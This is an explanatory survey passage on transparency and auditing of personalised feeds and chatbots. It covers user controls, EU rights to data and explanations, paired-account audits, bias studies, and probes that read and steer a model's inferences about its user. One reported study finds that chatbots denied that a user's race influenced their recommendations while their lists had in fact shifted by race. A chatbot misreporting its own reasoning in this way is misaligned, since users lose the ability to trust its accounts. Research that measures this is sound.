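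Controls need a different test from explanations. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 YouTube users for its 2022 report *Does This Button Work?*. A browser extension gave them a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the user's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a comparison group, none. Engadget reported that "don't recommend from channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12%, and "not interested", the control whose name best describes what users meant, 11%.

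Blocking a channel probably works better because it sets a rule that the recommender has to follow, while the other controls add one more signal to the many it uses. Similar videos can still come from other channels. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reported that 39.3% of respondents to an accompanying survey had noticed no change after using the controls, and that for 23% the unwanted videos went away for a time and then came back.

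These results are four years old, but a recent experiment on TikTok found a related problem. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how to clone an account by replaying its viewing history to a new one. TikTok treated the clones alike, so the researchers could change one action and attribute any difference in the feed to it. This method answers the what-if question without the company's help.

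They trained accounts to like cooking, fitness or sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Over the next 200 videos, some clones of these accounts skipped everything, while others watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced unwanted material, and the button usually did more than skipping. The button's effect may be stronger than the comparison suggests, because the accounts that used it also watched the videos, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest. But users can reach the button only through the Share menu or by pressing and holding a video, so many may never find it.

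In the last phase, some of the accounts started watching the topic again, and many of their feeds soon filled with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. A person who had started to enjoy cooking again would call it good service, and the records would look the same in both cases. Comparing these accounts with new ones that start watching the topic for the first time would measure how much of the old model survived. If the old accounts' feeds fill up faster, TikTok has kept the earlier interest despite the corrections. One of the researchers, Piotr Sapiezynski, went further in Northeastern Global News (2026), saying that users are ultimately at the company's mercy.

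None of this helps people who never open the controls. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), from an institute at Georgetown University, compares what Meta and TikTok tell European regulators with internal documents from lawsuits in the United States. Many of the companies' safety tools, such as reminders to take a break, had adoption rates below 2% among underage users. These tools limit use and don't show users the system's model of them, so the figure can't be applied to memory pages. But the comparison shows that a company can describe a control to a regulator as a safeguard while knowing that hardly anyone uses it.

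### The right to see the data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so they do not depend entirely on what companies choose to show. The regulation keeps the right of access that Kay cited from the 1995 directive. In a 2017 case about an examination candidate, Peter Nowak, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. On that reading, Jane can demand the value 0.8 for animal stories as well as the ratings behind it. She can also have inaccurate data corrected.

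This covers the knowledge question well when the user model consists of stored values. It works less well for a learned vector, because the GDPR requires information in an intelligible form, and a hundred unlabelled numbers are hardly intelligible. If a chatbot makes an inference while composing an answer but does not store it, there may be nothing to copy.

Researchers also rely on the right of access to collect data, as the donated ChatGPT histories show. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would let organisations refuse access requests or charge for them if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts interpret that condition, companies could try to refuse or charge people who request their data in order to donate it.

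### What platforms owe the users of a feed

For recommenders, the main law is the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and what options users have to change them. Because everyone gets the same text, Jane can learn that viewing time counts heavily, but not that her own viewing time put a particular film at the top. The duty is more specific for advertisements: platforms must make the main parameters used to select the recipient accessible from the advertisement itself. The Act therefore requires the kind of answer that Facebook's early explanations gave only in part.

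The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. On Meta's services, for example, users can switch to posts from accounts they follow in chronological order, as Meta's *User Control* describes. This is the off switch that Kobsa wanted, and it also helps explain the recommender, because a person who compares the two feeds can see roughly what the user model contributes.

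The comparison is of little use if the setting does not last. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one, and the court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to keep it in place.

These duties mostly do not apply to chatbots, because they cover services that spread users' content to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot that remembers the user does not fit that description, even when the chatbot recommends a film.

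### A refused phone contract

The strongest right to an explanation applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. The GDPR entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This requirement was unclear until the Court of Justice decided case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given an adequate one. The authorities in Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, so CK went back to court. The information that Dun & Bradstreet had supplied pointed to good creditworthiness, which conflicted with the refusal and made it harder to understand.

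The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient. The court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

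A made-up scoring rule shows what such an answer contains. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points. The rule gives 10 points for each year at the current address, up to four years, 25 for no missed payments and 15 for a permanent job. An applicant with two years at their address, one missed payment and a permanent job gets 35.

| Change in the applicant's data | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Refused |
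| Three years at the address | 45 | Refused |
| Four years at the address | 55 | Accepted |
| No missed payment | 60 | Accepted |

The table answers both the why question and the what-if question. It shows the applicant that the missed payment mattered, that waiting one more year would not help, and that waiting two would. If the applicant never missed the payment, the table also shows which entry to dispute. The full formula contains the same information, but most people would struggle to extract it from a real formula with hundreds of terms.

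The court said that a national court could accept this kind of answer in a case like CK's, but did not impose it on every automated system. The right does not normally cover Jane's front page or a chatbot's choice of restaurant either, because few such adaptations have effects as serious as a refusal of credit. European law is therefore most demanding about what-if answers for credit decisions, which people rarely face, and requires little of the systems they use every day.

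The EU's AI Act also entitles people to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision, even when a human made the final choice. This right applies only to decisions that have serious effects and involve a "high-risk" use on the Act's list, which includes hiring, education and credit but not ordinary recommenders and chatbots.

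The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest. The delay would cover the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but not the article that contains the right to an explanation. If the delay is adopted, someone who invokes the right before the postponed rules take effect may first have to argue that there is any system it applies to.

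### The trade secret objection

Dun & Bradstreet argued that an explanation would expose its trade secrets. The argument has some force. A credit agency sells its scoring method, and competitors could copy the method if the agency had to publish it. Applicants could also exploit it, for example by claiming a longer stay at their address. Under the GDPR, access should not harm trade secrets, but this concern must not lead to a refusal of all information.

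The court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that national law cannot replace this case-by-case weighing with a general rule, such as Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret.

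Explanations by example reduce the conflict further. The applicant in the table learns about three changes to one person's data, which aren't enough to reconstruct the whole rule. A competitor who collected such answers from thousands of applicants could recover much of it, so the company's risk depends on how many answers people pool. This is a reason to limit bulk requests, but a poor reason to refuse CK.

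Whether disclosing a scoring rule lets applicants cheat depends on the rule. If they respond by paying their bills on time, the lender gets what it wanted. Disclosure is a problem when the score relies on something that merely correlates with creditworthiness. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, gives the example of a lender whose model learns that people in good clothes tend to repay. An applicant who knew this could borrow a suit to get a better score. Kroll would reject such a model during testing, since clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and the lender would then have no rule of that kind to keep secret.

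However, the procedure protects only people who are willing to complain and wait. CK's dispute had been running for more than five years when the court ruled, and most people will not pursue a complaint for that long over a contract for €10 a month.

### Is inscrutability a choice?

Some companies withhold explanations as trade secrets, and others claim that nobody can explain what a complex system does. Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks that claim is almost always wrong. Somebody had reasons for deciding that the system was good enough for its purpose. Outsiders can examine those reasons, the system's design and goals, and how its outputs relate to its inputs, even if the steps in between are hard to follow. On this view, systems are opaque because the people who control them have left them that way, and critics who blame the technology excuse those people.

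The services in this section support much of the argument. No technical constraint forced Facebook to name only one attribute when it had stored them all, or TikTok to put "Not Interested" behind the Share menu. The chatbots allow a more direct comparison, because their makers face similar technical problems but disclose different amounts. Anthropic promises a complete list of what Claude remembers, while OpenAI offers a summary that it admits leaves things out. If both descriptions are accurate, at least some of those omissions are product decisions.

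The argument is weaker for the step from the user model to the output. Suppose ChatGPT has 30 remembered items available when it recommends a restaurant, and Jane wants to know which of them mattered. OpenAI could remove each item in turn, as Mynews might, but a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. It might need ten runs for each item and ten with nothing removed, which makes 310 runs. A company could afford that for a refused loan, or for a sample of answers it wanted to check, but not for every reply. So the obstacle is partly cost. The company still chooses what to spend, but that choice is easier to defend than hiding a button.

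Kroll anticipates some of this, conceding that systems which learn from data are generally hard to understand mechanically and that mathematics limits what anyone can prove about some programs. He replies that designers can work around those limits, run experiments or choose another method, and that using a system nobody has adequately examined is "malpractice". This is persuasive for credit scoring, where a short list of rules may do nearly as well as a complicated model. It is less persuasive for a chatbot, because no readable set of rules can do the same job, so avoiding the opacity would mean doing without the product.

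He also moves too quickly from what a company knows to what a user needs. Advertising companies have good evidence that their systems make money, and he treats their inability to say why one person saw one advertisement as merely a design choice. But a company can't answer Jane's question about her own page from evidence that its system works on average. It would also have to keep records or run tests.

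Kroll does not want a right to individual explanations because he fears that they will be "just-so" stories, plausible accounts that give false support to a bad system. The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested seven years later is less open to this objection, because anyone with access to the system can check it by changing the data and running the score again. His other objection, that individual explanations ignore how a system treats groups, still applies after the ruling. CK could learn that one missed payment made the difference but not whether the same missed payment would have counted against somebody else.

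## Audits that compare what different people receive

An audit can provide the comparison with other applicants that CK lacked. It tests a system from outside, either by feeding it controlled inputs or by collecting what real users receive.

### Why one user cannot make the comparison

Jane sees only her own front page, and her neighbour's is private. If the neighbour agrees to compare phones and the pages differ, Jane still cannot tell why. The two readers differ in age, habits and address, and one of them opened the newspaper a few minutes earlier, so any of these could have made the difference.

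She also has to choose a reference group, because the answer to "What do other people get?" depends on which people she means. Her page may be much like those of other people in her street, but differ from the average reader's and, in other ways, from what Mynews gives a new account.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, put the difficulty into a formula. They separate what a platform can see about a user, such as a stated age (s), from how the user behaves (π). Comparing two real people gives

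E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀],

where Y measures what a person receives, such as the share of political posts, and E is the average over many runs. Age and behaviour both change between the two halves. To isolate what the platform does because of age, an auditor needs

E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

with the same behaviour on both sides. Two real people will almost never behave identically, so auditors create accounts that do.

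### The paired-account method

An audit of how reading history affects results would go as follows.

1. Create two accounts, A and B, that are identical except for their histories.
2. Create another account, A′, that copies A in every respect, including its history. A and A′ are the control pair.
3. Send the same request from all three accounts at the same moment and from the same place.
4. Count how many results differ between A and A′. Nothing about the accounts can explain these differences, so they measure random variation.
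5. Count how many results differ between A and B, and subtract the figure for the control pair.

Suppose A and A′ differ in 10% of their results, and A and B differ in 22%. The auditor can attribute the extra 12 percentage points to personalisation. Without the control pair, the estimate would have been 22 points.

The subtraction doesn't identify which results were personalised. It also gives a slightly low figure, because the history might also have changed some of the results that changed by chance. If the two causes act independently, history affects 12 of every 90 results that chance left alone, or about 13%. The results from one set of accounts may also be unusual by chance, so auditors repeat the test with many requests over many days.

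Web search is the early case. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which extended a 2013 paper of the same name, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues found several reasons why identical searches return different results. Search engines update their indexes, return inconsistent results from different data centres, and test changes on some users. On Google, one search also affected the results of the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" got results about the shop's Hawaiian branch. This effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers left 11 minutes between searches.

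### Search results and missing posts

Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users and ran the same 80 searches from each person's account and from two nearly new accounts, which served as controls. Beyond the differences between the two controls, 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results differed for the real users. The top result changed least. On Google, results varied most for companies and political topics and hardly at all for factual searches such as "what is gout".

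To find the causes, the researchers then created accounts that differed in one feature at a time. Only location and being logged in had a measurable effect. Stated age and gender made no difference, and neither did a month of searching and clicking like a member of a particular demographic group.

These findings seem to conflict, since real people's search results differed but invented histories changed nothing. Location explains part of the difference, because Google showed participants shops near their homes even though the researchers had routed all the searches through one address. Real users also had years of history, compared with a month for the invented accounts. Hannák and colleagues therefore say their method can detect personalisation but cannot prove its absence. The figures date from 2012 and 2013 and are now less useful than the method.

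Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, used their program FeedVis to show 40 Facebook users everything their friends had posted next to the posts that Facebook had selected for them. This revealed what each user had been missing. It came close to showing users an example of other people's results, which interviews had lacked, but the comparison was with an unfiltered feed rather than another person's.

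Before seeing it, 62.5% of the users did not know that Facebook left anything out. Some thought a friend had stopped posting, or had chosen not to share things with them, when Facebook had hidden the posts. Among the 15 people who already knew about the filtering, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. People can therefore discover filtering by comparing how often their friends appear.

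Many participants were angry at first, particularly about missing posts from family and close friends. When the researchers let them rearrange the feed, participants changed the visibility level of 43% of their friends but only 17% of the posts, and more than half came to appreciate the filtering. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up message two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 21 had begun trying to influence it. These changes in how people used a service they already had are better evidence of interest than approval of a prototype would be.

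Morosini and colleagues applied the paired method to social media. They had AI agents run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the American election of November 2024. Each agent followed one of 14 personas, which determined how it reacted to posts. Accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see.

Averaged over all personas, these details mostly made no difference, but opposite effects in different personas cancelled out. If a higher stated age adds four percentage points to the share of political posts for one persona and removes four for another, the average effect is zero even though X treated both differently. An answer to "what do older people get?" may therefore be wrong for most older people. Significant effects within single personas were about twice as common as chance would produce. This is good evidence that X responds to such details,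 but roughly half of the individual effects could still be due to chance.

### What a name changes in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot's maker can run a more controlled comparison than outsiders can, because it can replay a real request and change only the stored information about the user. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this with the user's name at OpenAI, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next.

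In one example, the user asks for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT gave both kinds of answer, in proportions that differed between two user names. Changing "5" to "some" in the request made the proportions the same for both names.

Because replies vary by chance, a single pair can't show stereotyping. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of replies, John gets engineering and Mary gets education 30 times, while the reverse happens 20 times. The 20 reverse cases indicate how often chance alone produces a difference like this. Subtracting them from the 30 leaves 10 in 1,000, a net stereotyping rate of 1%. The reverse cases serve the same purpose as the control pair in a search audit.

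Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies. A language model compared the replies and flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on ordinary English requests. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. For story requests, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, and stayed below 1% for the others. Human ratings largely matched the language model's on gender but less so on race, so the racial results are less certain.

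These rates measure only the effect of changing a name. Users also differ in what they ask and how they write, and a test that gives everyone the same message removes those differences.

### When the chatbot denies any influence

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven models to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or through interests and organisations associated with a group, and others gave no sign of it. The researchers used official statistics to calculate the share of people in each recommended place who belonged to the user's group. They then asked the model whether race had influenced its recommendations.

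The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that three of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | Race not revealed | Revealed, influence denied | Revealed, influence acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The denials are somewhat informative, because the model tended to acknowledge an influence when its lists followed race most closely. But even when it denied any influence, its lists had shifted towards the user's group. This was also true for Hispanic and Asian users, and for universities as well as neighbourhoods, with one near tie.

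Some of the denials may still be accurate despite this pattern. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average of 17.1% would arise if about one denial in five came with a list as skewed as the acknowledged ones and the rest were accurate, or if race had slightly affected every list. A user who receives a denial cannot tell which case applies, so asking the chatbot is a poor substitute for comparing its answers. All seven models date from 2024, and the rates may differ for their successors.

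Users who revealed nothing about their identity got nearly the same lists as users who said they were White. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average share of White residents was 42.6% when the user revealed nothing, and 42.4% when the user revealed being White and the model denied that this had any influence.

### One identity, several signals

Later audits disagree about how much identity matters. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently changed answers about medicine, law, politics, benefits and salaries. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the applicants' names differed. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant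 after they corrected for the number of tests, since 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives on average by chance. The choice between asking a model to rate applicants and asking it to rank them affected the results about as much as the names did.

One reason for the disagreement is that researchers signal identity in different ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested four signals with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Two were memory entries, one giving the user's name and the other stating race or gender. The others were dialect and an earlier conversation. The researchers chose questions for which race and gender should not affect the answer, and put them to GPT-5.2 and two small open models.

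The way users signalled their race affected the models' answers more than the race itself. The shifts in the answers had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users who signalled their race in the same way, but only 0.66 between users of the same race who signalled it in different ways. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An audit that used only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals about a third of the time.

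*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise found that different signals produce different disparities, and that the most explicit signals have stronger effects. The low rates OpenAI measured with names therefore can't be assumed to hold for dialect, or for a memory entry that states the user's race.

### Audits of memory

A stored profile can affect answers that have nothing to do with the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding with questions about how fictional people would feel, then repeated it with user profiles in the models' instructions. Each profile had an advantaged version, with money and useful connections, and a disadvantaged one.

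The correct answers do not depend on who is asking, yet the profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.9% without a profile to 81.6% with advantaged profiles and 76.6% with disadvantaged ones. But GPT-OSS 20B improved from 63.6% to about 70% with either kind of profile. For Claude, comparing advantaged users only with disadvantaged ones would have revealed the gap of under three points between them but missed the drop of more than ten points that affected both.

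Fang and colleagues supplied the profiles themselves. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) instead asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste the same questions into their own chats. The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the underlying models through the programming interface, which has no memory. On a question about which companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers without memory but only 35% of those from users' accounts.

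It is unclear how much of this difference memory caused. The researchers measured random variation through the programming interface, not in the chat service, which may add its own instructions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) shows that results from one do not reliably carry over to the other. A proper control would put the same questions to pairs of identical new accounts in the chat service.

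Auditors can work directly through chatbots' websites. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this with five chatbots, using accounts for invented people. They gave each person unusual personal details, so that any later mention of a detail had to come from the account's memory and not from the model's general knowledge. The same accounts would suit a paired test in which two have identical memories and a third has one entry changed.

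### What a measured difference leaves open

An audit shows that changing an input changes the output, but several mechanisms could produce the same change. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess each user's race. On the salary questions, GPT-5.2's suggestions differed by about $1,200 depending on the race it guessed, while the race the researchers had signalled made no significant difference. OLMo 2, one of the small models, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other models. It may have reacted to the wording alone. To separate these mechanisms, researchers need access to a model's internals, so that they can change its representation of the user without changing the wording.

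Jane also cannot learn from an audit what her neighbour receives. The audit's accounts resemble groups of people, and no auditor has copied the neighbour's history. Even a perfect estimate for readers of the neighbour's age and interests would be an average over many pages, and the neighbour's page might not be among them.

Finding a difference does not show whether the user wanted it. Some Black students want a chatbot to suggest historically Black universities, and Kantharuban and colleagues argue that ignoring identity would give these students worse service than people the default already suits. A student who only mentions volunteering for a local charity has not asked for such suggestions. The chatbot might give both students the same list, so an auditor needs to know what each user wanted as well as what they received.

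Models sometimes personalise answers with plainly irrelevant details. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models brought users' ages and finances into answers that did not call for them, and *OP-Bench* (2026) found that chatbots retrieve memories that have no bearing on the question. Users may not object, since people in the *Tailored to you* (2026) experiment rated chatbots with and without personalisation as equally appropriate and competent. But they rated only the replies they had received, and might have judged differently if they had seen both versions.

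### How a service could answer directly

A service has the model, the memories and the request, so it could make the comparison for its users. The simplest version shows Jane her own result next to the result for a default user the service knows nothing about, which reveals nobody else's data.

Most of the components needed to make this comparison in a chatbot already exist. *ConMem* (2026) generates an answer with and without one particular memory, then has a language model label the change as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) removes identity details from a request unless the correct answer depends on them, then answers the edited request. A chatbot could show that answer beside the personalized one. It would have to generate several of each, because a user might otherwise mistake random variation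 for the effect of what the chatbot remembers about them.

Comparison with a default user is limited because the default suits some people better than others. In tests by Kantharuban and colleagues, the default list was close to what White users received. A Black user who compared their own list with the default would learn that revealing their race had changed the result, but not that White users get the default list without revealing anything. A small set of invented users would show this. Jane could choose a retired farmer or a student who follows football and see the front page each would get. Tutor3's coloured text does something similar for lessons.

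Invented users can reveal private information about real ones. Suppose an online bookshop recommends what similar customers bought, and lets Jane invent a customer. She enters three obscure books that she knows her neighbour owns. If nobody else has bought all three, the shop will match the invented customer with the neighbour and recommend the neighbour's other purchases. To prevent this, the shop could offer only invented customers it has designed itself, or require that each recommendation be based on many real people's purchases. Both precautions make the comparison less specific.

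Statistics about real users have a similar problem. Imagine that Mynews shows Jane that 3 of the 12 subscribers in her street have debt advice on their front pages. One neighbour cancels, and the next day the figure is 2 of 11. If nothing else has changed, Jane can tell that this neighbour was getting debt advice. Mynews can prevent this by reporting only on large groups or by adding small random errors to the counts, but then she cannot learn much about her own street.

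Researchers face the same limits when they ask companies for data. Wang and colleagues want access to anonymised user profiles, or to synthetic ones that match the real population. Synthetic profiles are usually safer, because a distinctive history can identify a person even without a name. In its own audit, OpenAI used software to remove personal details from private chats before a language model read them. It published only totals and general descriptions, and took its examples from public collections of conversations. This protected the users, but nobody outside the company can check the figures against the same chats. An independent auditor working inside the company under the same rules could check them without publishing the chats.

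## Tests of what a language model has inferred about its user

An audit can't show whether a model has inferred something about its user or is only reacting to the wording, so researchers also examine the model's internals.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list at every layer of its network. Later layers use these numbers, called the model's internal activity, to choose the next word. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model answers in euros. If the person had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the model would have inferred a Japanese setting.

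The network computes such an assumption afresh in each conversation. The assumption is part of the chatbot's user model, but it exists only in the network's activity. So Jane could find her chatbot's memory page empty and still get answers shaped by a guess about her age or income.

### How to read and change an inference

A probe estimates one property from the activity:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers at one point in the network, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts the total into p, a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect conversations with known labels, such as "older adult" or "not older adult". They adjust w and b, without changing the language model, until p is high for the first group and low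 for the second.

Suppose w and h each have only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and Jane's conversation produces h = (1.5, 0.5). The total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p is 0.88, and the probe classes her as an older adult.

Steering changes the activity while the model is composing its answer. It replaces h with h + Nv, where v is a direction, such as w, and N sets the strength. With v = w and N = −1, Jane's activity becomes (−0.5, 1.5), the total falls to −3 and p falls to 0.05. Because subtracting w always lowers the total, the only evidence is whether the chatbot's answer changes to suit a younger person.

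The probe addresses the question of what the system knows about its user, and steering partly addresses what it does for other people. With steering, Jane can keep her wording the same and see what the chatbot would tell someone it took to be younger, without needing anyone else's data. As with an audit, she still can't see what the chatbot actually tells her neighbour.

### A dashboard for four attributes

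Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built both techniques into a chatbot that ordinary people could use. They worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta whose activity at each layer is a list of 5,120 numbers. They chose four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The study had no suitable set of real conversations with labelled users, so it used 13,900 conversations written by GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat, in which the user played an assigned role. GPT-4 then guessed the roles. Its guesses matched the assigned label in 88% of the conversations generated for age, 93% of those for gender and 95% of those for socioeconomic status, but it often could not determine education.

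To read an attribute, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applied the probe to the model's activity at the last word of that sentence. To steer the model, they trained a second set of probes on its activity at the end of the user's message.

To test steering for each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite values of the attribute. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its value, and guessing would succeed about half the time.

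| Attribute | Values | Accuracy of reading probes | Steering success with reading probes | Steering success with steering probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or beyond | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 93% | 97% |

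The reading probes were slightly more accurate than the steering probes at identifying users' attributes but worse at changing the model's answers. So the direction that best reveals an attribute is not necessarily the one that most affects the model's behavior.

Steering sometimes changed more than the chatbot's tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A user who got that answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

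### What 19 people did with it

The finished dashboard, TalkTuner, sits beside the chat and shows the most likely value of each attribute with a percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown". Users can pin a value, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

Nineteen people tried three versions of the chatbot: one without the dashboard, one with it, and one that also had the controls. They asked for a travel itinerary, an exercise plan and advice on what to wear to a party. Most were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before.

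After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants reported about themselves 78% of the time, well below the accuracy on the synthetic conversations. Real people probably give fewer hints than invented characters, since the synthetic conversations were written under instructions to reflect the user's gender. Accuracy averaged over all turns was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

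A reading that was wrong about the user could still be informative. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classed him as female. The probe had correctly detected the mistaken assumption behind the answers, which a user needs to know about to correct it.

Nearly half the participants found biased answers by using the controls. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status lower. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A woman who got better answers that way said she was sad that the settings that produced them did not match her profile.

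The same woman became curious about "what would other people's answers look like", a question hardly anyone raised in the earlier interviews. Having a control that produces another person's answer seems to prompt the question, although one participant isn't enough to show how often.

Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.0), but ratings of a prototype don't show that people would keep using it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether participants could distinguish an effect of pinning from ordinary variation between two answers.

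### What is true and what the model assumes

The case of the man who kept getting dresses shows a problem with how researchers usually train probes. They label conversations with facts about the users, so the probe learns to predict those facts, when the aim is to find out what the model assumes. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, point out that neither Chen's team nor Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, who trained similar probes in 2025, separated the facts about users from the model's assumptions.

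An alternative is to test the chatbot's "revealed belief" about an attribute of the user. Researchers add a question whose answer depends on that attribute, such as where the user can renew a driving licence, and have another language model judge what the answer assumes. If the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The researchers repeat this and average the results.

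The researchers then trained a decoder, a second copy of the language model that takes the first copy's activity as input and answers written questions about it, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user. The training examples covered 74 attributes, such as how often the user exercises. The researchers held back six more to test whether the decoder also worked on attributes that were not in its training examples.

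The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with survey data about the participants. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the decoder's answer matched the participant's stated gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief about that gender 73% of the time. As intended, the decoder was better at identifying the model's belief than the participant's gender. A probe trained on stated gender matched the revealed belief less often than the decoder did.

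The revealed belief is an unreliable standard. When the researchers asked the model for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation. For gender, they found two requests that worked with the small model, one for an imaginary encyclopedia entry and one for an imaginary obituary, and kept only conversations in which both gave the same gender. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and for other attributes, every request they tried was heavily biased. A language model may make different assumptions about a user depending on the task, just as Personis could return different values for one person depending on the resolver. If so, a dashboard with one value for gender would oversimplify, even if its probe were accurate.

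### Turning activity into sentences

A decoder answers only the questions that people think of asking it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs no question. One copy of the model turns a sample of the model's internal activity into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry as much of the original information as possible. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

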